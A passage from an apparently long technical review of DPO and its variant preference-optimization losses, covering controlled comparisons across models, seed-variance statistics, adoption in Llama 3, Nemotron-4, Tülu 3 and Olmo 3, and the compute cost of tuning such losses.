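| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
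| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

The extra SFT stage did not help ORPO while its loss still included an SFT term. Removing that term from the second stage added more than ten points on AlpacaEval 2 and brought ORPO level with DPO, given a standard error of about 0.85 for each model. ORPO's poor results in earlier comparisons therefore reflect the merging of SFT with preference training, and are little evidence about the odds ratio. ASFT gained less from separating the two stages, rising from 14.5 to 16.4.

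In the main experiment with the same model, tuning β then added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On summaries of Reddit posts, it added 7 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. This brought ASFT to 87.2%, only slightly behind the other methods, on a task it would have appeared to fail without β.

For the main comparison, the team ran SFT on UltraChat, a public collection of dialogues, and preference training on UltraFeedback. They tested each loss with at least six values of β and four learning rates. Choosing the best of 24 or more results inflates the scores somewhat, but it does so for every loss. The table shows results from two of the experiments. GPT-4o judged summaries from a 3-billion-parameter Llama against reference summaries.

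| Loss | Type | Reddit summaries, 3B: wins | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% |

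On summarization, seven of the eight losses scored within 2.4 points of each other. With 500 test posts, the standard error of each score is about 1.3 points, so the test can't rank those seven.

The 8-billion-parameter chat models show a clearer pattern, with all four pairwise losses scoring higher than all four pointwise ones on every chat measure. If the type of loss made no difference, a split this clean in favor of the pairwise losses would occur with a probability of 1/70, or 0.014, because there are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four. The pattern also held for the average of each loss's three best settings on AlpacaEval 2, so it doesn't depend on one lucky run. It appeared again with Mistral 7B on both benchmarks. In mathematics tests with Qwen 2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, the pairwise losses did at least as well as the pointwise ones.

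The difference between the groups calls for caution, because DPO's Arena-Hard interval overlaps with APO-Zero's, and Cal-DPO mixes the two types by adding two terms for the individual rewards to DPO's pairwise loss. The cleanest comparison is between ORPO and ASFT, which apply a logistic loss to the same odds and differ mainly in whether they score the responses together or separately, and ORPO led by 7.4 points. Scoring responses by odds rather than by their ratio to the reference model made no consistent difference.

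Gorbatovski and colleagues found no pairwise loss that clearly beat DPO. SimPO's 2.5-point lead on Arena-Hard is within the error margins, and IPO matched DPO here, after trailing it in all four of the SimPO team's setups. The comparison did not include KTO, the best-known pointwise loss. The result makes a weakness in KTO more likely, but KTO has a moving reference point, which none of the four tested losses has.

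The amount of SFT data also affected the methods' ranking. With about 10% of UltraChat, or some 21,000 dialogues, each method reached at least 95% of its full-dataset score. With only 1 to 5%, DPO and IPO did best, which suggests that a reference model is more useful when the starting model is weak. At 3%, ASFT overtook ORPO and SimPO.

### Why pairwise losses might do better

Gorbatovski and colleagues propose an explanation based on the average score a model gives to all responses to a prompt. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between two scores. It pushes the chosen score up as hard as it pushes the rejected score down, so it does not directly change the average. A pointwise loss does. If a model has limited capacity, they argue, this adjustment uses up some of the capacity needed to correct pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

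The invented pair from the first section shows the difference. If both its log-ratios were 30 lower, its implicit rewards at β = 0.1 would be −2.8 and −3.1. DPO would still push the chosen reward up and the rejected one down, each with a weight of 0.43, because the gap between them hasn't changed. If the same rewards replaced the log-odds in ASFT's preference term, the chosen reward would get an upward push of σ(2.8) = 0.94 and the rejected one a downward push of σ(−3.1) = 0.04. Almost the whole update would go into raising their average, although the pair was already in the right order.

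NCA and similar losses are meant to behave this way, because it keeps chosen responses from losing probability. If the explanation is right, that protection also makes ranking worse. Gorbatovski and colleagues leave open whether removing such a bias is good or bad.

They also use the idea to explain why the gap between the two types appeared only in some experiments. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity to both adjust the average and fix the ranking. On a very hard one, it has too little capacity for either type to do well. The choice matters only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. They count summarization as easy, chat with the 3-billion-parameter model as hard, and chat with the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models as intermediate.

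This explanation fits the results, but so does the simpler explanation that the scores left little room for differences to appear. That happens when almost every loss wins more than 90% of comparisons, and also when scores are very low, and no 3-billion-parameter model scored above 7% on Arena-Hard. The team reports small controlled experiments and an analysis of real data in support of its theory. Even so, the evidence is stronger for the finding that pairwise losses did better on mid-sized chat models than for the team's explanation of it, and both apply only to training on fixed datasets.

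### Twenty losses with five seeds

Training the same model with different random seeds, which change the order of the data, gives different scores, but most papers on new losses report only one run. Li (2026), in the March preprint *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with 20 losses, including DPO, using five seeds for each. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, and the score is the share of the 1,319 test problems that the model solved.

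Testing many losses at once makes false positives more likely. A result usually counts as significant if it would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real difference. With 19 comparisons against DPO, about one would pass by luck alone. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.26% here. The table lists some of the losses.

| Loss | Mean score | Standard deviation over seeds | Difference from DPO | p-value |
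|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2% | 1.6 | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.4% | 1.6 | +1.7 | 0.22 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – | – |
| APO | 48.1% | 2.7 | −1.7 | 0.32 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

No loss was significantly better than DPO after the correction, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that people can safely use plain DPO and that loss functions are the wrong place to look for improvement.

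The data support a weaker conclusion. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but ORPO led by four points and still missed the corrected significance threshold. DPO's scores varied so much between seeds that a loss function with the same variation would have needed a lead of about 6 points to be significant. Taken by itself, ORPO's result is compatible with a true lead of between about 1.3 and 6.9 points.

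The order of the losses may not be random, either. The two highest-scoring losses, ORPO and DPOP, both include a term that helps keep the chosen response probable. In Li's separate comparison of five methods with three seeds each, IPO scored 3.2 points higher than DPO, and the worst IPO run beat the best DPO run. SFT alone scored 54.4% there, higher than every preference loss. Meng and colleagues had also found that an SFT term protected mathematical skills. Losses that keep good answers likely may well have a modest advantage on mathematics, but a test with five seeds is too small to confirm it.

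An advantage like this might not matter much outside the task. Across the three-seed runs and one set of reinforcement learning runs, the best and worst methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K. On MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, the same methods were only 0.54 points apart, less than the standard error of a single score. On three tests of general reasoning, the spread was 0.47 points. The reinforcement learning method, which trains on fresh answers from the model, scored 58.0% on GSM8K, 8.9 points above DPO.

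Li also estimates that the choice of loss changes scores by about 1 point, compared with about 50 for model size. The 1-point estimate looks too low. It matches the 1.2-point spread of DPO, IPO and KTO in an early set of runs, where a software bug made every seed use the same data order. After Li fixed the bug and retrained the models, the spread was 3.2 points. It is also unclear why, in the 20-loss experiment, 12 of the losses had the same final training loss for all five seeds when the reported test scores vary for every loss.

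The study has other limits. It has one author, covers one model family and trains only on grade-school mathematics with machine-made preferences. It also uses the same settings for every loss instead of tuning each one separately. A few of the losses may not be the ones their names suggest. For example, Li's list describes ODPO as online DPO, but the ODPO of February 2024 is an offline loss with an offset for the quality gap.

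### SimPO's worst and best results

SimPO's result depends heavily on those shared settings. Li writes that each variant ran with its published defaults, but lists a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues had recommended a β of 2 to 2.5 and later used 10. A β of 0.1 suits DPO's summed log-probabilities, but SimPO averages them over the length of the response, so the differences are far smaller and need a larger multiplier.

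The target margin per token, γ/β, is 5 here, compared with 0.12 to 0.8 in the best settings of the SimPO paper. To reach it, a typical token of the chosen response would have to be about 150 (e⁵) times as likely as a typical token of the rejected one. The loss also keeps pushing on pairs the model has already separated. As the difference in average log-probability grows from 0 to 1, a pair's weight in the gradient falls by only 4% at β = 0.1, compared with 71% at β = 2. SimPO has no KL penalty or SFT term to restrain the model. The small β probably explains much of the 11.5-point deficit, although only a new run with a larger β could prove it. Either way, the result is weak evidence of how SimPO performs at its recommended settings.

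With a 7-billion-parameter model and the same β, SimPO solved the most problems, at 85.8%, against 83.9% for DPO, 81.4% for IPO, 80.2% for KTO and 76.4% for SFT. Li calls this a complete reversal of the ranking at smaller sizes and attributes it to scale. The evidence for SimPO's first place is thin. The seed bug affected the 7-billion-parameter runs and Li did not repeat them, so each method in effect had one run. SimPO's 1.9-point lead over DPO is also small compared with the four-point difference between two DPO runs at 3 billion parameters.

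The scoring rule matters even more. These figures count an answer only if it has the required format. Under a more flexible rule, DPO scored 85.0% and SimPO 81.0%, which puts SimPO below IPO and KTO as well as DPO. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal and suggests that models learn the format better from losses that don't use a reference model.

The reversal could also have come from the settings. Li kept the learning rate and β constant across model sizes, but Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of DPO settings reversed between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters in a newer generation of Qwen models. A loss could therefore rise or fall in the ranking just because the shared settings suit it at one size and not another. A still larger benchmark, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), can't resolve this question because, according to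 Li, it covers 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs but only one model size.

### Prompts from another domain

All these tests used prompts similar to those in the training data. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (January 2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras examined what happens when the prompts differ. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B with DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO on one kind of prompt and tested them on another. The task changed from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news, from answering engineering questions to answering cooking questions, and from refusing help with cybercrime to refusing help with violence.

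The gap was widest in summarization. The Llama model trained with SFT and DPO on Reddit data beat the human reference summaries 89.9% of the time on Reddit posts but only 58.1% of the time on news articles. For GRPO the figures were 62.6% and 58.8%. Karouzos and colleagues interpret the smaller drop as a sign that GRPO generalizes better. But the two methods did almost equally well on news articles, and DPO's drop was larger because it had improved far more on Reddit posts, the kind of text it was trained on.

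New data changed the results much more than a new loss did. The researchers had a stronger model write summaries of news articles, then trained on pairs with these as the chosen responses and the original summaries as the rejected ones. DPO's win rate on news rose by 20 points to 78.5%. ORPO reached 82.4% and KTO 83.0%, but plain SFT on the stronger model's summaries did just as well, at 83.4%. Training on a tenth of the new data gave similar results. The drawback was that different summaries of the same article became nearly identical in meaning, and about 10% of all summaries followed one template that the stronger model also used.

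The safety test shows that the choice of loss can matter in particular cases. After SFT on responses from the stronger model, 95.6% of OLMo's answers to prompts about violence were safe. DPO on the same kind of data lowered this to 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%. The drop did not occur with the Llama model, so it isn't a general property of DPO.

### What a missing difference proves

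The next table compares the variants with DPO in the two controlled studies. Each number is the variant's score minus DPO's, in percentage points.

| Loss | Chat, 8B (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | Mathematics, 1.5B (Li) | Mathematics, 7B (Li) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | +0.1 | +2.6 | −2.5 |
| SimPO | +2.5 | −11.5 | +2.0 |
| ORPO, after separate SFT | +1.9 | +4.1 | not tested |
| KTO | not tested | +0.7 | −3.6 |
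| Cal-DPO | −3.8 | +2.4 | not tested |

The studies agree that no variant reliably beats DPO, but they disagree about almost every individual loss. Only ORPO came out ahead in each test, by margins that could be due to chance, and it started from models that had already gone through SFT or instruction tuning. The advantage of pairwise losses did not appear in Li's 1.5-billion-parameter runs, where Cal-DPO and KTO scored slightly above DPO. At 7 billion parameters, KTO, the only pointwise loss tested, scored below DPO, IPO and SimPO under the strict scoring rule. This would fit the view of Gorbatovski and colleagues that the advantage depends on the task and model size, but a single run per method is weak evidence.

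A non-significant result means only that the data could have arisen by chance if two methods were the same. Showing that they are nearly the same requires a confidence interval that excludes every difference large enough to matter. Gorbatovski and colleagues come fairly close to this on summarization, because most of the losses differ by so little. Li's intervals are much too wide, and include improvements of several points. Gains of that size would be worth having, since switching to another loss takes almost no work once the code exists.

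These results undermine the typical claim for a new loss, that it beats DPO by a few points. Gains of that size are smaller than the effect of poor settings, and in Li's experiments they are not much larger than the effect of the random seed. They may still be real for the model and data tested, but readers can't assume they will carry over to another model, as SimPO's and IPO's changing rankings show.

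Better evidence is practical to collect for small models. If scores vary between seeds as much as DPO's did in Li's main experiment, having an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two losses takes about 80 runs of each, before any correction for multiple comparisons. At 20 minutes per run, that is about 27 hours on a single H100 GPU for each loss. With the 7-billion-parameter model, where a run takes six hours, it would be about 480 hours, even with only one setting tried.

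## Adoption by model developers and later variants, 2024 to 2026

Controlled comparisons found no variant that reliably beats DPO. Developers who publish their training methods seem to agree, since most of them kept DPO and borrowed one or two parts from its variants. Closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic disclose little about their training, so the preference losses they use are mostly unknown. OpenAI offers customers DPO fine-tuning, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used it to train gpt-4.1-mini at four values of β. The availability of this service is not evidence of how OpenAI trains its own models.

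### An added likelihood term in Nemotron-4 and Llama 3

NVIDIA released Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the model's preference training began with DPO plus a weighted SFT term on the chosen responses. NVIDIA used a reward model to select pairs with good chosen responses, so that the SFT term wouldn't teach the model poor answers.

NVIDIA then trained the model for three rounds with a new loss, Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO). A reward model had labeled most of the preference pairs, so NVIDIA knew how much higher each chosen response had scored than the rejected one. RPO trains the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards to match the gap between those scores. The target is therefore small for a near tie and large for a clear win, whereas IPO uses the same target for every pair. NVIDIA wanted to prevent overfitting,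 as DeepMind had with IPO.

Meta followed in July with Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. Meta kept β at 0.1 and made two changes to the loss.

Meta's first change was to leave formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, out of the loss. With these tokens included, models sometimes repeated the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta suspected that the loss was pushing the probability of these tokens both up and down, because they occur in both the preferred and rejected responses.

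The second was an SFT term on the chosen response with a weight of 0.2, meant to preserve formatting and keep the chosen response from becoming less likely. It resembles Reasoning Preference Optimization, which is also abbreviated RPO but has nothing to do with NVIDIA's method. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives that loss as

L = L_DPO − α E[ (1/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) ]

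If Llama 3's SFT term also averages over tokens, it is a small correction at first. In the invented pair from the first section, DPO raises the log-probability of the 40-token chosen response with a weight of 0.043, and the SFT term adds 0.2/40 = 0.005. Once DPO's margin reaches 3, its weight has also fallen to about 0.005. The SFT term therefore has the most influence on pairs that the model already separates well. Meta explains both changes but gives no scores for them, so it is unclear how much either helped.

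Meta put at least as much effort into the data. It repeated the whole procedure six times, mostly using new pairs from its best recent models, and discarded pairs that annotators had judged nearly equal. Although DPO had replaced PPO at Meta, the company kept a reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 answers per prompt for SFT.

### Tülu 3 and length normalization

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open training recipe for Llama 3.1 models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and reports scores for the losses Ai2 considered. Ai2 trained an early SFT model on UltraFeedback and averaged the results over a set of benchmarks.

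| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Only length-normalized DPO improved on the SFT model, and Ai2 adopted it with β = 5:

L = −E[ log σ( (β/|y_w|) log( π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) ) − (β/|y_l|) log( π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

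In the example pair, dividing the log-ratios of 2 and −1 by the token counts gives 0.05 and −0.05. The margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. Like SimPO, this loss needs a larger β than plain DPO.

Meng and colleagues had tested this loss only to help explain why SimPO worked. They recommended SimPO itself, writing that it "consistently and significantly outperforms" existing methods, but it made the model worse in Ai2's test. The SimPO team's main results came from chat benchmarks, whereas Ai2's average also covers skills such as mathematics, where performance had dropped in some of the team's own runs.

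The evidence for length normalization is weaker than it appears in the table. Ai2 ran plain DPO only once, for three epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. With the same learning rate and number of epochs, length-normalized DPO scored 46.8, 53.4, 55.2 and 55.7 at four values of β, which is no better overall than plain DPO. Its best score came from a one-epoch run, which Ai2 did not try with plain DPO. At β = 5, going from three epochs to one raised the score by 3.9 points, so shorter training may explain the win just as well as length normalization.

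The length-normalized loss spread anyway. Ai2's earlier model, described in *OLMo* (2024), used DPO with β = 0.1. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained its successor, OLMo 2, on the official preference data using the length-normalized loss with β = 5. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied Ai2's recommendation to eight SFT models, including those of SmolLM3 and Apertus, but these experiments don't show which loss the developers of SmolLM3 and Apertus used. The paper calls DPO "inherently length-normalized", which is true of Ai2's version but not of the original.

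Ai2 also computed the reference log-probabilities before training, a way to save memory that the SimPO team had mentioned. Combined with processing the chosen and rejected responses separately, this reduced memory use and left the training loss almost unchanged, which weakens the practical case for losses without a reference model.

PPO still took about 14 times as much machine time as DPO. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, while a DPO run took 4 hours on one. PPO also scored slightly lower, although Ai2 had not tuned the reward model and thought that more work could improve the result.

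### Better pairs instead of a new loss

Changing the preference pairs could make a much larger difference than changing the loss. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* took the finished SFT version of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and trained it on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response. The average score rose from 57.2 to 63.4 with DPO and to 62.4 with SimPO. On UltraFeedback, SimPO had lowered the score of an earlier checkpoint by about three points or more. The two tests also used different settings, but the choice of pairs probably explains much of the difference in results.

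Delta learning is based on the idea that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than how good either one is. Ai2 built the preference stage of its next model on this idea. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the good responses available were no longer useful for SFT, so Ai2 paired them with much worse ones and trained with DPO. In the data for reasoning models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the chosen responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected ones.

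AMD reused this dataset in 2026 for Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO at first made the model less accurate than it had been after SFT, although the same recipe worked without this problem in an ordinary model. The developers suspected the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the subnetworks, because they had set these up for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. After they switched the mechanisms off, DPO improved the model's answers and preserved its reasoning. Without this test, they could have blamed DPO itself and invented another loss.

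### Checkable rewards and GRPO

Tülu 3 also introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for a method that soon drew attention away from offline losses. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. Ai2 set the reward to 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It used roughly 30,000 prompts, made up of math problems and instructions that a program can verify. Ai2 ran this stage after DPO, using PPO.

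Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not require training a reward model. It also makes sampling new answers during training, which DPO avoids, more valuable because each answer can be scored reliably. However, RLVR only works for tasks with checkable answers, so preference pairs remain useful for qualities such as tone and helpfulness.

The Chinese company DeepSeek brought this approach wide attention in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1, which it trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO scores several answers from the current model to the same prompt, then makes those above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Because it compares scores with this average, it doesn't need PPO's separate value model.

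### Fresh responses compared with a new loss

Fresh responses can also help when there is no program to check them. In *MaPPO*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with an iterative version. In both, the model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest became the pair. For offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses. For iterative DPO, they split the prompts into three parts, and the latest model wrote the responses for each part. They also tested their own offline loss, MaPPO. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 scores.

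| Starting model | DPO | Iterative DPO | MaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 18.2 | 17.1 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.5 | 29.5 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.7 | 17.9 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.2 | 19.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0 | 33.8 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.8 | 45.1 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46.3 | 51.1 | 51.7 |

Iterative training helped four of the seven models, three of them by about 5 points or more, and the declines in the other three are small enough to be chance. On Arena-Hard it helped all seven, by 2.8 points on average. But MaPPO's average gains over DPO were larger on both benchmarks, at about 6 and 7 points, so this experiment doesn't support the view that fresh responses matter more than the loss function.

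The earlier experiments by Liu and colleagues and Li's tests on school mathematics show a clearer advantage for fresh responses. Lan and colleagues' offline data already came from the starting model, which may explain why replacing it had less effect. Lan and colleagues also developed MaPPO themselves, so its large gains need independent confirmation.

### MaPPO, InSPO and ξ-DPO

MaPPO (Maximum a Posteriori Preference Optimization) addresses pairs in which both responses are good. In one of the paper's examples, both responses correctly calculate how long a printer needs for 200 pages, and the reward model scores them 0.95 and 0.91. DPO lowered the chosen response's log-probability from −14.3 to −121.5, while MaPPO raised it to −10.4. The loss multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by the difference between the two reward scores, Δ:

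L_MaPPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) ) − Δβ log( π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

In the printer example, Δ is 0.04, so the loss pushes the rejected response down with only 4% of the weight it uses to push the chosen one up. MaPPO is therefore close to SFT on the chosen response when the two responses are nearly tied, and it is the same as DPO when Δ = 1.

Lan and colleagues derive Δ from a prior probability, but their formula for that prior gives values above 1 whenever the rejected response's implicit reward is positive and Δ is below 1, so MaPPO is better treated as a way of weighting pairs. They say it adds no hyperparameters, but it needs reward scores, and their scale changes Δ. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding the factor to DPO, iterative DPO, SimPO, IPO and CPO improved each method by 0.8 to 7.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 5.3 to 14.7 on Arena-Hard.

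Li, Lan and Qi (2025), in *InSPO*, changed what the model sees during training. The policy's probability for each response is computed with the other response in view:

L_InSPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x, y_l)/π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x, y_w)/π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

They prove that the best policy that sees an alternative response is at least as good as the best one that sees only the prompt. But the finished model answers without seeing an alternative, so the proof doesn't cover how people use the model. They expect what the model learned from comparing responses to carry over.

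Li and colleagues applied this change to DPO, IPO, ORPO, R-DPO and SimPO on two models. They report gains of 0.6 to 8.5 points in length-controlled win rate, but their results also include a gain of 0.1, two cases of no change and a loss of 0.1. Training took about 21% longer. The baselines were models that the SimPO team had already released, whereas Li and colleagues trained the new versions for three epochs with different software. Some of the gains could therefore come from the training setup.

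The third method, ξ-DPO from May 2026, sets a target ξ for the ratio introduced in the SimPO section. With a_w and a_l for the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, the full loss is

L_ξ-DPO = E[ LeakyReLU( ξ − (a_w − a_l)/|a_w + a_l| )² ]

The LeakyReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero, so pairs that have already passed the target have little influence. The example pair has a ratio of −0.02. It would reach 0.35, one of the targets in the paper, if its averages were −1.2 and −2.5.

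Fan and colleagues set ξ so that 95% of pairs start below it when a strong reward model made the labels, and 99.9% when a weaker one did. On all four models tested, ξ-DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO, IPO, CPO, KTO, ORPO, R-DPO and SimPO. It led SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points, but on one model it scored below AlphaDPO, a SimPO variant with an adaptive margin. Without the LeakyReLU, the loss pulls pairs back toward the target, as IPO does, and this cut the score on that model from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the 24.0% it had before preference training.

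The DPO baselines in the two papers differ enough to call for caution about both sets of results. On Mistral-7B-Instruct with the SimPO team's preference pairs, DPO scores 26.8% in the InSPO paper and 20.3% in the ξ-DPO paper. That 6.5-point gap is about twice the 3.1 points that InSPO added to DPO on the same model.

Two variants from later in 2026, *PORT* (*Preference Optimization via Robust Token-Level Reweighting*) and *GAW-PO*, give tokens different weights. *GAW-PO* starts from Ai2's published Olmo 3 SFT model and uses 209,000 of the pairs that Ai2 released with it.

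### What developers took from the variants

None of the developers discussed here reports using IPO, KTO, ORPO or SimPO in a final recipe, but two components of these methods did reach released models. Tülu 3 adopted length normalization by way of SimPO's ablations, and the training objectives for both Llama 3 and Nemotron-4 include an SFT term like the ones in CPO and ORPO. NVIDIA also used RPO to train a released model, but had invented it for that purpose. There is no similar evidence yet that MaPPO, InSPO or ξ-DPO has been used outside research papers.

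Developers were therefore persuaded more by the problems the papers identified than by their claims of better methods. They took answer length and falling probabilities seriously, but solved these problems with small changes to DPO. This is a small sample of open developers, and others may have chosen differently. KTO's adoption is especially hard to judge because the companies with the most thumbs-up and thumbs-down data often don't publish their methods.

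## How low the barrier to entry was

Researchers produced DPO variants very quickly, though developers adopted few of them. The table lists when each of the best-known losses became public, how many calendar months that was after DPO, and the number of authors listed on the full paper.

| Loss | First public | Months after DPO | Authors | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | May 2023 | – | 6 | Stanford University, CZ Biohub |
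| IPO | October 2023 | 5 | 7 | Google DeepMind |
| KTO | December 2023 (full paper in February 2024) | 7 | 5 | Stanford University, Contextual AI |
| CPO | January 2024 | 8 | 8 | Johns Hopkins University, Microsoft |
| ORPO | March 2024 | 10 | 3 | KAIST |
| SimPO | May 2024 | 12 | 3 | University of Virginia, Princeton University |

After IPO, another well-known variant appeared every month or two. Counting lesser-known ones, at least 23 variants were public by the end of 2024, or more than one a month.

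The five variants have 26 authors in total, and ORPO and SimPO needed only three each. But only those two came entirely from universities. DeepMind produced IPO, and KTO and CPO had authors at companies.

### A few lines in an existing program

Lambert describes the typical variant as "often a one-line change" to DPO. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) prints code for three of the losses, and the code supports his description. Each function takes the same four log-probabilities and computes the log-ratio gap, which the code calls `logits`, and the functions differ only in their last line.

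| Loss | Last line of the function |
|---|---|
| DPO | `losses = -F.logsigmoid(beta * logits)` |
| SLiC, without its SFT term | `losses = torch.relu(1 - beta * logits)` |
| IPO | `losses = (logits - 1 / (2 * beta)) ** 2` |

Not every variant was this easy. KTO needs a program that reads single labeled responses and estimates a reference point from mismatched ones.

The rest of the training program already existed in TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), an open library from Hugging Face. The library's manual page *DPO Trainer* begins with a complete example that trains a small Qwen model on UltraFeedback. After two import lines, the example specifies the model and the dataset and starts the training.

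In Hugging Face's TRL library, the `loss_type` argument selects the loss. An older version of the *TRL documentation* already listed the hinge loss and IPO as options. The list has since grown to 15 values, including NCA, robust DPO, BCO, two versions of APO, and a length-normalized loss that the documentation credits to SimPO. Users can also combine losses by giving each a weight, such as 0.8 for DPO, 0.2 for BCO and 1.0 for SFT in the documentation's example. Someone with an idea for a new loss could therefore add one function to a widely tested program and compare it with the older losses there.

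### The Zephyr recipe

In the fall of 2023, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues published *Zephyr*, which supplied data and settings that made DPO work well. They fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B on UltraChat, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. A stronger model had already ranked the UltraFeedback responses, so the team needed no human annotators. On MT-Bench, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat.

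The team also published the recipe, which takes one command for SFT and one for DPO on a machine with eight large GPUs. Lambert, a Zephyr co-author, recalls that many groups had struggled to reproduce RLHF and that most open chat models had only gone through SFT. He credits Zephyr, Tülu 2 and other models from that fall with opening "the floodgates of post-training research".

Later papers relied heavily on Zephyr's models and training code. For SimPO, Meng and colleagues followed the Zephyr pipeline in their Base setup and built all their training on its code. The KTO and ORPO experiments also used Zephyr models. IPO needed neither, because it was tested only on small bandit problems.

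### What a run and a sweep cost

The costs below are rough estimates based on the hardware that teams reported, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The first row is for the small dataset of about 7,000 pairs that Lu and colleagues used. The second is based on Zephyr's use of 16 A100 GPUs for two to four hours.

The other rows are estimates of the compute needed for tuning, based on the settings that Meng and colleagues list for each loss and an assumed 32 GPU-hours per run, the low end for Zephyr.

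| Job | Arithmetic | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short run | 8 GPUs × 0.5 hours | 4 | $8 |
| One Zephyr run | 16 GPUs × 2 to 4 hours | 32 to 64 | $64 to $128 |
| Tuning DPO | 3 values of β × 4 learning rates × 32 | 384 | $768 |
| Tuning SimPO | 2 values of β × 6 of γ × 4 learning rates × 32 | 1,536 | $3,072 |
| Tuning all nine losses in one setup | 244 combinations × 32 | 7,808 | $15,616 |
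| The same in all four setups | 976 combinations × 32 | 31,232 | $62,464 |

The last two rows are probably too high. Meng and colleagues don't say that they tried every combination, and they trained on H100s, which are faster than A100s.

Scoring one model on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench also takes 1,965 calls to the judge (805 + 1,000 + 160), which cost about $39 at an assumed 2 cents each. Training and judging one model would then cost at least $103, and a full DPO sweep about $1,240. If the SimPO team had run every combination and judged every model on all three benchmarks, its comparison would have cost about $100,000.

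A university group could easily afford to try a new loss, but comparing it fairly with eight well-tuned baselines might cost hundreds of times as much. This gives researchers a financial reason to leave the baselines at their default settings.

Smaller models are much cheaper to train. In a single-author paper, Li reports about 240 training runs that took roughly 235 H100-hours, which comes to less than $1,000 even at $4 an hour. Li's software contains 51 training algorithms, and adding another requires only its loss function. But Li lacked the resources to train all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model, the size at which most papers on variants start, and used LoRA instead.

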